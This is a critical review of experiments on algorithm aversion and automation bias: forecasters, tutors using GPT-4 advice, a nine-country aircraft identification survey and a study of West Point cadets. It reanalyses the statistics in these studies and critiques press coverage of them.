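The two groups were about equally accurate with human advice, but the online workers were more accurate with algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they were reluctant to use the algorithmic advice. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the professionals discounted the advice, because it rests on only three events. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.5. The advice scored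 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on the British departure. But it put the probability of the sanctions at only 12%, and it scored 1.55 when they came two days before the deadline. Its average over the three events was 0.68, worse than answering 50% every time. On the sanctions question, anyone whose initial forecast was above 12% did better by ignoring the advice.

The experiment also cannot show that professional training caused the discounting, because the two groups differed in other ways. The professionals were 96% men, compared with about half of the online workers, were seven years older on average, and were competing for a different prize. People who said they were more familiar with algorithms took less advice from either source, but the researchers did not randomise familiarity.

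### Tutors and online participants

The more recent *AI Knows Best* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) helps show what experts gain and lose by holding back from following algorithmic advice. In the study, 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 online participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise, for example, mentions the student's effort rather than natural ability. Participants judged 20 cases without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with advice from GPT-4, a large language model. The advice was either a label alone or a label with written reasons, highlighted words or both. It was right in 16 of every 20 cases.

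The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, depending on whether GPT-4 was wrong or right about the case.

| Condition | AI wrong: tutors | AI wrong: online | AI right: tutors | AI right: online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI shown | 51.6 | 53.6 | 25.1 | 22.3 |
| Label only | 66.0 | 75.5 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| Written reasons | 75.0 | 79.7 | 15.6 | 11.5 |
| Highlighting | 65.4 | 79.2 | 20.2 | 9.9 |
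| Highlighting and reasons | 71.8 | 83.9 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Chen and colleagues call the errors in the first two columns over-reliance and those in the last two under-reliance. But people who saw no advice (top row) still got more than half of the cases in the first two columns wrong, so the effect of the advice is the change from that row.

Wrong advice raised the online participants' error rate by 22 to 30 percentage points and the tutors' by 14 to 23. Correct advice lowered it by 9 to 14 points for the online participants and by about 5 to 10 for the tutors. In three of the four AI conditions, the online participants over-relied significantly more than the tutors and under-relied significantly less. In the fourth, which gave only written reasons, the differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

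These results are consistent with expertise lowering reliance on good and bad advice alike. The tutors benefited from their caution when GPT-4 was wrong, while the national security professionals seem to have missed out on good advice.

Whether caution improves accuracy depends on how often the aid is right. In every 20 cases, 4 came with wrong advice and 16 with right advice. Across the four AI conditions, tutors made 0.4 fewer mistakes than online participants on the 4 cases with wrong advice, but 1.2 more on the other 16. Tutors got 71.6% of all cases right, compared with 75.5% for online participants and 80% for GPT-4 alone. If each group's error rates on right and wrong advice stayed the same, tutors would get more cases right than online participants only if the aid was right less than about 58% of the time.

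The tutors also seem to have been no better than the online participants at telling good advice from bad. Average rates of agreement with right and wrong advice in the AI conditions give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4 for both groups. The response bias (c) is about −0.7 for the tutors and −1.0 for the online participants, so the tutors were less inclined to accept GPT-4's advice. These estimates are rough because nobody recorded a first answer before the advice appeared.

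### Skill and confidence

The tutors were no better at the task than the online participants, so greater skill, which would have been a good reason to rely less on the AI, does not explain why they did. Without AI, the tutors got 69.6% of cases right and the online participants 71.4%, a difference well within chance. All participants had just completed a short lesson on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22.

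People's confidence in their own forecasts is a plausible cause, and one of the 2015 studies offers some randomised evidence for it. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and paid others under stricter rules. The lenient rule made people more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 compared with 2.67 on the five-point scale) and less likely to choose the model, although confidence in the model was about the same in both groups.

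*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that experts tend to under-rely on advice and novices to over-rely on it, but its own study counts people as experts if they see themselves as knowledgeable, whatever their credentials. Actual skill made no systematic difference to how people handled advice in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed. Training that raised people's confidence more than their skill might therefore increase algorithm aversion, though none of these studies tested that directly.

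Aversion also appears in higher-stakes work, among Israeli soldiers deciding on strikes and physicians who do not use good advice. According to *Advice taking in medical decision making* (2026), nobody has yet directly compared clinicians' preferences for human and algorithmic advice, so it is unclear whether physicians are averse to algorithms or to advice in general.

But professionals sometimes accept algorithmic advice too readily. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which teachers were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh grade if they believed it came from AI rather than a human colleague. Almost all the airline pilots in the 1998 simulator study shut down an engine because of a false fire alert. The pilots may have been more easily swayed than the national security professionals because they saw the alert first,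 whereas the national security professionals committed to an answer before seeing any advice. But the tutors also saw GPT-4's label before answering and still relied on it less than the online participants did, so order cannot be the whole explanation.

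## The nine-country aircraft identification experiment

In the photograph and forecasting experiment by Logg and colleagues, people who said they were more familiar with algorithms took less advice from any source. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) expected a more complicated relationship, in which people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

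The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance. About 1,000 adults took part in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults. The fieldwork took place in 2022, according to Kahn and colleagues, who later reused some of the data as a comparison group for West Point cadets.

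### The task

The paper's 2023 preprint describes the procedure. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then classified ten more, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds each and some features partly or completely hidden. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so respondents could not check the advice by eye.

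After each first answer, a "team member" usually gave advice, and the respondent could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly assigned each round to one of nine conditions.

| | Adviser | Description of the adviser | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human analyst | Extensively tested and trained | Right |
| 2 | Human analyst | Extensively tested and trained | Wrong |
| 3 | Human analyst | Still in testing and training | Right |
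| 4 | Human analyst | Still in testing and training | Wrong |
| 5 | AI algorithm | Extensively tested and trained | Right |
| 6 | AI algorithm | Extensively tested and trained | Wrong |
| 7 | AI algorithm | Still in testing and training | Right |
| 8 | AI algorithm | Still in testing and training | Wrong |
| 9 | None | None | None, and no chance to switch |

This design made the advice right about half the time however it was described, so the "extensively tested" algorithm was no more accurate than the one still in testing. Respondents had no way of knowing this in advance. Their own answers were little better than the 50% expected from guessing, with an average of 2.65 correct out of 5 (53%) in the practice rounds.

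The main outcome was the switching rate, the share of rounds with advice in which people changed their first answer. It averaged 23%. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds, and a person who always followed it would have switched about 50% of the time. The rate also includes changes made after the advice confirmed the first answer.

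### Difficulty, described competence and trust

Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and describing a human analyst the same way raised it by 1.6 points. People switched most often when the adviser was an extensively tested human. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often if it was an AI than if it was a human.

One regression in the preprint covers all 90,160 rounds, including about 10,000 in which nobody received advice or could switch. It appears to show that people switched 4.5 points more often for AI advice overall. If the analysis counts the rounds without advice as decisions not to switch, they alone would produce a gap of about that size.

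Switching was higher in the harder rounds, by 3.5 points when the advice came from an AI and by 4.1 points when it came from a human. The harder rounds always came last, so these increases may partly reflect tiredness or growing familiarity with the advisers.

Respondents who got every practice aircraft wrong later switched their answers in just over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. With advice from the extensively tested human analyst, however, people switched about 24% of the time regardless of their practice score. Horowitz and Kahn use practice scores as a measure of self-confidence, because feedback told people how well they had done. The scores also measure skill, which is a better reason than self-confidence for ignoring advice.

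To measure trust in AI, the researchers asked whether respondents agreed with seven statements, such as that AI is exciting or that it is sinister. In the simple averages, people with the lowest trust switched least, and the description of the AI's testing mattered more to people with above-average trust. The regressions support this less clearly. In the four that also include AI background or one of its components, the coefficient on sentiment towards AI is negative but statistically significant at the 5% level in only one.

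Even a clear link between trust and switching would not show whether trusting people make worse decisions. *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on checking AI suggestions, gives better evidence on this because it measured accuracy, which was higher among people sceptical of AI.

### The AI background index

The AI background index combines three measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Familiarity, weighted at 40%, covers how much people have heard about AI or studied it. Experience, also 40%, covers programming and the use of applications such as translation tools, chatbots and search engines, including whether people recognise that these use AI. Knowledge, the remaining 20%, is measured with two quiz questions.

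Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions completely correctly, so the researchers gave knowledge the smallest weight. Flaws in the questions may partly explain why so few did. The expected answer to the question about types of AI is "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning". Those are types of machine learning, which is only one branch of AI, so an expert could reasonably choose "None of the above".

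Horowitz and Kahn then estimated how often people would switch after AI advice at each level of the index, holding other measured characteristics at their averages.

| Measure | Switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret the low starting point as slight algorithm aversion, the peak as automation bias and the decline as a move towards appropriate reliance.

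### Where the curve bends

The estimates for the whole index come from a regression in which the log-odds of switching depend on the index, b, and its square:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²

A curve of this form peaks at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The next table shows the curve's values when the constant is set so that switching starts at the reported 20%.

| AI background index | Position in the sample | Estimated switching |
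|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest | 20% |
| 0.20 | Median | 23% |
| 0.31 | Top quarter begins | 24% |
| 0.42 | Peak of the curve | 25% |
| 0.86 | Highest score recorded | 19% |
| 1 | Highest possible score | 16% |

The reported end point of 16% therefore applies to a score that nobody achieved. Over the range of observed scores, the estimate rises from 20% to 25% and then falls to 19%. More than three-quarters of respondents were on the rising part of the curve, and the estimate for the median respondent is less than two percentage points below the peak.

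According to Horowitz and Kahn, the simple averages instead peak near the middle of the sample, at an index of about 0.2, and decline beyond about 0.31. Both versions rise and then fall, but they lead to opposite predictions about whether a typical member of the public who learned more about AI would switch more or less.

The top end of the curve is the least certain, because few people scored that high. A squared term forces the fitted curve to be symmetric around its peak, so the many people with low and middle scores help determine its shape at the top. The regression also uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, apparently because many respondents gave no usable answer about their politics or their attitudes to AI. People who answer "don't know" to questions about AI may well know the least about it, and leaving them out could distort the bottom end of the curve too.

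### Whether the peak is automation bias

The curve shows how often people switched, regardless of whether the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn describe the 20% rate at the bottom of the index as aversion and the 16% rate at the top as appropriate reliance. The rates alone can't justify this distinction, because if aversion means switching too little, the people at the top would be more averse.

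It is also unclear how often respondents should have switched. The peak rate of 25% can be too low, given what respondents knew, or too high, given how accurate the advice was. A respondent who had got about half of the practice aircraft right, and then heard that an algorithm had undergone extensive testing, had good reason to follow it every time, which would have meant switching in 50% of rounds. But the advice was no better than a coin toss, so nobody gained from following it unless they could tell when it was right.

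The bottom of the curve may not show algorithm aversion, because the same people may also have been reluctant to take advice from a human analyst. The national security professionals, for example, discounted advice from both people and algorithms. The experiment included rounds with a human analyst that could help settle this, but Horowitz and Kahn fitted their curve only to the rounds with AI advice.

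The best evidence that people with more AI background use advice better is a supplementary analysis of accuracy. It measures the share of switches to the advised answer that went from wrong to right rather than from right to wrong. Among respondents who got fewer than three practice aircraft right, this share rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Someone whose first answers were right half the time and who followed advice at random would score 50%, so the increase suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong. But the analysis leaves out cases in which people kept their first answer, so it cannot show whether people with more background also rejected less of the right advice.

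Kahn and colleagues found that AI background did not predict who followed an AI's wrong advice in the easier rounds. That analysis combined cadets with young, university-educated members of the public and tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed an effect that rose and then fell as AI background increased. Still, it is the more direct test of automation bias.

### The Dunning-Kruger comparison

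Horowitz and Kahn describe their curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who perform badly at something tend to overestimate how well they did. In Kruger and Dunning's original 1999 research, the least competent people overestimated themselves the most, whereas Horowitz and Kahn's curve peaks past the low end of the scale.

It looks more like the "beginner's bubble" in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), by Sanchez and Dunning. In four of their six studies, people learned tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They were not overconfident at first, but became so after a few attempts because they quickly formed elaborate, mistaken theories about how to do the task.

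Beginners in those studies overrated their own judgement, which would normally make people take less advice. *Knowing About Knowing* predicted this effect and tested it in an experiment with 249 people. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reports that, as predicted, those who overestimated their competence tended to rely on AI too little. Overconfidence can produce automation bias only if people overestimate how well they understand AI and therefore expect too much of it. Horowitz and Kahn suggest this, but they did not measure whether respondents overestimated their understanding of AI.

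Psychologists also disagree about the original Dunning-Kruger effect. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* summarises an analysis by Dawson and de Meza, who attribute the effect to a statistical illusion. Some people with very low test scores were unlucky, so their estimates of their own performance look too high, while some with very high scores were lucky, so their estimates look too low. After correcting for this, they found that the most able people tended to be the most overconfident.

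Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, answered earlier criticism of this kind with a study that sorted economics students by their grades in previous courses and then compared their predicted and actual results in a new exam. The effect was somewhat smaller but remained. Critics replied in *The Psychologist* that poor insight among weak performers explains only a small fraction of the usual pattern.

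Because of this dispute, the Dunning-Kruger effect lends the curve little extra support. The dispute does not directly undermine the aircraft results, because Horowitz and Kahn did not compare people's test scores with their estimates of those scores.

Other research on AI knowledge gives mixed support for the curve's shape. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found across several studies that people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it, apparently because it seemed more magical to them. In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test of AI knowledge, and those who scored lower were more willing to let a chatbot help with their written assignments.

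In an experiment with 1,006 people, the relationship reversed for tasks that did not seem to require distinctly human qualities such as emotion or humour, and people who knew more about AI were keener to use it. Recognising an aircraft by its wings and tail seems closer to this kind of task, which would fit the rising part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve. However, Tully and colleagues mostly measured general willingness to use AI, and a person can be keen to use a tool and still check its answers.

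### If people learn more about AI

The experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and taught none of them about it. The curve is therefore no direct evidence that a short course on AI would take people from wariness to overconfidence, or that a long course would make them sensible. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, politics and country, but people who have chosen to learn programming may also differ from others in their general willingness to take advice.

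The same problem limits what the curve can predict about the public today. If AI knowledge has risen since 2022, the fitted curve implies slightly more switching. If a median respondent's index doubled from 0.20 to 0.40, their switching rate would rise from about 23% to 25%, and their index would have to pass about 0.64 before they switched less than in 2022. The simple averages, which peak near the median, imply that the same person would now switch less. Kahn and colleagues expect little change because they think the average person would still be at an early stage of learning about AI.

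A higher score might also mean something different today. People can raise their score by following AI news, using a chatbot or realising that a search engine uses AI, without learning anything about when an algorithm is likely to misidentify an aircraft.

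## West Point cadets compared with the public

The nine-country experiment asked ordinary adults to identify military aircraft, which few of them would ever have to do. Three years later, its designers and a colleague at the US Military Academy at West Point gave the same task to cadets there. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and instruction in AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

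### Two samples, three years apart

In May 2025, the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 (45%) completed the survey. They received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The comparison group was the 702 people in the 2022 data who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same ten rounds of aircraft identification.

Kahn and colleagues tested two opposite predictions about automation bias. The first was that cadets might show more of it than the public, because modern warfare rewards speed, officers who know their own limits may defer to a machine that seems accurate, and most of them lack technical knowledge of AI. The second was that cadets might show less, because they study military technology and decision-making and expect to use AI systems in combat. A third hypothesis was that cadets would show less algorithm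 aversion in either case, since military training encourages people to rely on decision-support systems.

| | Cadets (2025) | Public (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Average age | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| AI background index (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
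| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The groups match on age and university attendance but on little else. The difference in practice accuracy matters most. Guessing would have given 50%, so most of the public apparently could not do the task, although most of the cadets could.

### How often they followed wrong advice

To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against the picture and the guide. Cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer in 20 of 516 counted trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%), a difference too large to attribute to chance.

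The researchers then ran a regression on only the easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, adjusting for attitudes to AI, AI background, practice accuracy, age and sex. The modelled error rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These rates are roughly double the earlier ones because they exclude trials with correct advice, which were about half of the total. Twenty errors in half of the cadets' 516 trials is 7.8%, and 143 errors in half of the public's 1,592 trials is 18.0%.

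Both sets of figures understate how often people gave up a right answer when wrong advice contradicted it, because they include trials in which the advice agreed with a wrong first answer. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as during practice, wrong advice contradicted the cadets about 199 times, and they followed it about 10% of the time. It contradicted the public about 414 times, and they followed it about 35% of the time. The cadets had a right first answer to give up in a larger share of trials, so including the other trials does not create their advantage and probably understates it.

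### Switching and the description of the adviser

Cadets also changed their answers less often overall, but the paper gives two different sets of switching rates. The tables of descriptive statistics give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, the same rate as in the full 2022 sample. The text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Counting the rounds without advice as decisions not to switch would lower the tables' rates only to about 12% and 20%, so that can't explain the discrepancy.

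The figure in the text may include only changes that adopted the advice. If so, about half of all changes came after advice that agreed with the person's first answer, and these look more like second thoughts or careless clicking than persuasion. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. By either measure, cadets switched about 40% less often than the public.

The cadets responded more than the public did to the survey's description of how well the adviser had been tested. By the measure used in the text, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference in either group. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with an AI and 6.1% with a human, and the public switched in 12.1% and 11.1%.

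Kahn and colleagues connect this with West Point's aim of teaching "justified confidence", which means expecting as much of a system as its accuracy warrants. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but the supposedly better-tested adviser was no more accurate, so the extra switching did not improve their answers on average. This is evidence that cadets take account of a system's credentials, but not that they can tell which of its answers are wrong.

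This may also mean that the cadets read the survey more carefully. Someone who notices a phrase about testing probably also examines the wing tips closely, and that care alone could produce higher practice scores and fewer commission errors.

### The algorithm aversion figure

The researchers report algorithm aversion rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, which they count as evidence against their third hypothesis. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice, and that accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice may need separate remedies. However, the rates probably do not measure algorithm aversion, which casts doubt on a finding that would otherwise be important for anyone designing a course.

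The reported totals of 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets probably include every easier round with AI advice, because they are close to the expected numbers of such rounds. Each of the 702 members of the public did five easier rounds, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 1,560 trials. The same calculation for the 236 cadets gives about 524. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these trials.

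If so, the method counted many people who already agreed with the AI as averse to it. The researchers defined following the advice as switching to match it, so someone who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed would count as having rejected correct advice.

The rates are also too high to count only the trials in which people refused a correction. The AI's advice was right in about half of the trials, and the public's first answers were wrong about half of the time, so right advice would have contradicted a wrong first answer in roughly 24% of the public's trials. For cadets the figure is about 12%, so even refusing every correction could not have produced a rate of 45% in either group.

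The regression's sample size also fits this explanation. The regression covers 870 trials with wrong advice. Including all such trials would give about 920 after leaving out people with no score for attitudes to AI, while including only those where the advice contradicted the first answer would give about 540.

The reported totals could also come from counting only contradicting advice, but across all ten rounds. That would conflict with the researchers' description of their method. It would also mean that at least 44% of the cadets' first answers in those trials were wrong, compared with 23% during practice. The harder rounds would have lowered their accuracy, but probably not by that much. All of this is inferred from the published totals, and Kahn and colleagues do not describe their measure this way.

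On this reading, a person who never changed an answer would get an aversion score of about 50%. A person who accepted every right correction would still get a score equal to half of their first-answer accuracy, because right answers that the AI confirmed also count toward the score. The lowest possible score is therefore about 38% for cadets and 26% for the public. The next table uses the same assumptions to estimate how each group responded to advice that contradicted their first answers.

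| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Estimated trials in which wrong advice contradicted the first answer | 199 | 414 |
| Share of that advice followed | 10% | 35% |
| Estimated trials in which right advice contradicted the first answer | 59 | 382 |
| Share of that advice rejected | 51% | 80% |

If these estimates are roughly right, cadets were considerably less averse to the algorithm than the public, as the third hypothesis predicted, and the reported similarity between the two groups comes from the scoring. Cadets would also have distinguished good advice from bad, since they followed about half of the right corrections and a tenth of the wrong ones.

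The estimates are fragile, however. Ten more or ten fewer trials with right advice, which could easily happen by chance, would put the cadets' rejection rate anywhere from 37% to 67%. The public's figures also imply that people followed 35% of contradicting advice when it was wrong but only 20% when it was right, which is hard to believe. Perhaps their first answers were more accurate in the easier rounds than during practice, or the advice was not evenly split between right and wrong. It is safest to treat the comparison of algorithm aversion as unresolved.

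Kahn and colleagues also report that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The scoring makes this almost inevitable, because a person who ignored the adviser completely would score about 50% for aversion and zero for automation bias.

### What the cadets thought of AI

The survey measured attitudes as net agreement, which is the percentage of people who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree.

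| Statement about AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

Cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the public. The largest practical difference was in their views of AI's accuracy, since people who doubt that AI is more accurate than humans have a reason to keep their own answers. Kahn and colleagues see these views as further support for the prediction that cadets would show less automation bias.

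Attitudes toward AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in the paper's regression. The two groups also had almost the same overall trust in AI. The paper describes the difference, 0.61 compared with 0.59, as highly significant, but its test counted each person ten times, once for every round. Counting each person once lowers the test statistic from 5.5 to about 1.7, which is below the usual threshold for significance. The differences in AI background are large enough to remain significant after the same correction.

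### Why training cannot get the credit

Skill at the task is a strong alternative explanation for the difference between cadets and the public. Someone who can identify an aircraft by its wings and tail can tell when the AI is wrong, whatever they have learned about algorithms, while someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to it. Much of what the study counts as automation bias in the public may therefore come from people who knew they could not do the task.

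The regression adjusts for practice accuracy and still finds a gap between the groups, but this doesn't rule out a difference in skill as the cause, because a score based on five aircraft is a poor measure of skill. If everyone in a group guessed, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the public's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25. Luck could therefore account for about four-fifths of the variance in the public's scores. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only a small part of the difference in skill, and the estimated effect of being at West Point includes the rest.

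In the 2022 data, Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched answers after AI advice 1.1 percentage points less often for each additional practice aircraft they had identified correctly. The cadets identified 1.25 more aircraft than the public on average, which would explain about 1.4 points of the nine-point gap between the switching rates in the tables. Skill could explain several times more than that, because luck in the practice scores weakens their measured relationship with switching.

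Sex probably explains less of the gap. Women in the 2022 data switched 3.5 points more often than men after AI advice, so the smaller share of women among the cadets would account for only about one point of it.

Nationality is harder to account for. The public sample comes from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country. Comparing the cadets only with young Americans would be better, but if the 702 people were spread evenly across the countries, fewer than 80 would be young Americans.

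The cadets had also chosen a military career, and West Point had selected them from its applicants. Those who took part volunteered at their course director's request, in return for course credit, and may have had professional reasons to care about identifying an aircraft correctly. Polling firms recruited the public sample. Any of these differences could have affected how hard people tried, and the survey did not measure effort.

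### AI background as an explanation

AI background did not predict errors in the regression, although people who knew more about AI should have made fewer errors if instruction in AI protected the cadets. The estimate leaned slightly towards more errors with more background, but was well within chance. The gap between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for AI background, so the results do not support the idea that AI knowledge explains it. They also do not rule out a benefit from AI knowledge, because cadets made only 20 errors and the index measures only general familiarity.

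Kahn and colleagues also argue that cadets are further along the nine-country study's curve towards appropriate reliance. For the new paper, they raised the weight of knowledge in the index to a third because 14% of cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, which almost nobody had done in 2022. They also added field of study to the measure of experience.

With roughly the old weights, the average score would be about 0.39 for cadets and 0.25 for the public. The average cadet is therefore close to the fitted curve's peak at a score of 0.42, and the curve predicts slightly more switching by cadets (about 25%) than by the public (about 24%). The simple averages from 2022, which start to fall at a lower score, fit the cadets better. But neither predicts a gap as large as the actual one (14% for cadets and 23% for the public), so something other than AI background must account for most of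 it.

### The three-year gap

The public took the test before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cadets took it about two and a half years after the release. Kahn and colleagues give three reasons for thinking the samples are still comparable.

They point out that the aircraft task has not changed and requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of recognising the aircraft, but people also had to decide how much to trust something called an AI algorithm. By 2025 that phrase may have reminded them of chatbots they had seen make mistakes, which could explain why cadets doubted that AI was more accurate than humans.

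The researchers also doubt that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed much, especially outside the United States. However, the comparison group is young, university-educated people, whose experience of AI has probably changed more than average. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to wider use of AI since 2022.

The paper's remaining argument is that the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training, which does not depend on when the public data were collected. This assumes what the comparison was meant to test. If young civilians had also become more sceptical by 2025, the old data would make the cadets look unusual when they were not. Surveying students in the same month as the cadets would have settled this at modest cost.

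### Other limits of the study

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not detect omission errors or separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer. They call for similar tests of non-commissioned officers, other military branches and officers later in their careers, who may be more or less prone to automation bias or algorithm aversion. They also warn that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the organisation, and tests of individual operators would not reveal it.

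The paper's claims about training vary in strength, and only the more cautious ones fit the study, because no participant received an intervention. In the introduction, the researchers write that they cannot definitively prove that training made appropriate use more likely, and elsewhere they describe the cause as beyond the scope of the paper. In the conclusion, however, they write that the results suggest educational interventions and training can reduce some of these biases.

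### What West Point had taught them

It is also unclear how much AI instruction the cadets had received. Kahn and colleagues quote West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a "structured, progressive pathway" from the basics of AI to applied expertise. According to the same document, a compulsory introductory course in computing, cyberspace and AI, called AI105, begins with the Class of 2029. Those cadets entered the academy in the summer of 2025, after the experiment, so the cadets in the study had not taken the course as part of the new curriculum.

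The cadets had received some teaching about AI. Grazier explains in *Embracing the Future*, an article for the academy's alumni magazine, that all cadets took a computing course, CY105, usually in their first year. It covered the strengths and weaknesses of AI and its social, ethical and military effects. In spring 2024, instructors changed the final project so that cadets had to use generative AI to make something that neither they nor the AI could have made alone. The cadets in the study were at least 21 years old, so most of them had probably finished CY105 before this change.

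Cadets who were not studying engineering or computer science also took CY305, a course on the basics of cyber operations and machine learning, usually in their third year. A compulsory philosophy course included a laboratory session on the ethics of autonomous weapons. The academy's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield".

This is a reasonable general education in AI, and it may well encourage caution. But it has little in common with the training that reduced errors in older laboratory experiments, where operators practised with a particular aid and saw it fail. Neither Grazier nor West Point mentions exercises in which cadets receive both right and wrong recommendations and then learn which they should have rejected. Much of the teaching Grazier describes is about using AI productively, which could just as easily increase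 reliance.

Some later work at the academy is closer to the decisions that officers will face. Bartelt (2026) reports in *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that three cadets in the Class of 2026 worked on software that teaches people to make responsible tactical decisions with autonomous weapons. The software analyses a user's decisions and gives them an ethical score. It could not have influenced the 2025 results unless cadets had already used it, and receiving an ethical score is not the same as practising spotting wrong advice.

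### How the press reported the study

Defense One's headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents a difference between groups as an effect of training. The article says West Point's AI theme and related efforts "seemed to work". But the researchers did not test the cadets before this teaching, or test similar cadets who had not received it, so nobody can tell whether the teaching worked.

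Defense One also describes an automation bias error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the experiment did not use a chatbot. Respondents read one sentence in which an algorithm identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could not ask it questions, and it gave no reasons. The cadets' results are a poor guide to how they would treat a chatbot, because its fluent explanation might be more persuasive than a bare label, or might give a careful reader more chances to notice a mistake.

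According to the article, cadets were more likely to consult "the tool's own confidence indicators". In the experiment, the indicator was a statement about how much testing the adviser had undergone. It did not include the algorithm's confidence about a particular aircraft, which is the information that would help someone decide when to overrule it.

The article also reports net agreement as if it were the share of people who agreed. Net agreement that AI was dangerous was +36.2 for cadets and +16.2 for the public. If everyone had either agreed or disagreed, 68% of cadets and 58% of the public would have agreed, so the figures do not mean that cadets were twice as likely to think AI was dangerous. The paper makes the same mistake with these two numbers.

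Horowitz's own claim was weaker than the headline's. He told Defense One that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole. The study does make training against automation bias worth testing, and a military academy would be a good place to test it.

### A trial that would isolate training

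Researchers could start inexpensively by using the introduction of AI105 to compare two classes. They could give the same test to the Class of 2028, which entered before the course became compulsory, and the Class of 2029, each at the same point in their studies. Both classes went through the same selection process and similar military training. But they would differ by a year's exposure to AI outside the classroom, and any other curriculum change in that year would confound the comparison.

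A randomised trial would avoid these problems. The 2025 study recruited from a single compulsory course with 529 cadets, enough to divide into groups. Researchers could randomly assign class sections rather than individuals, because cadets who sit together would discuss the lessons. Some sections would take a general lesson on how AI works and where it fails. Others would spend the same time practising with the aid and learning after each round whether its advice had been right. A control group would have a lesson on an unrelated subject and take the AI training after the test, so that nobody missed out.

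All the cadets would first practise identifying aircraft until they reached the same standard. Otherwise, a lesson that only made them better at recognising wing shapes would seem to have taught them to judge the AI. The aid's errors would also need a pattern that cadets could learn, such as misidentifying aircraft whose tails are partly hidden. In the 2022 and 2025 experiments, the errors were random.

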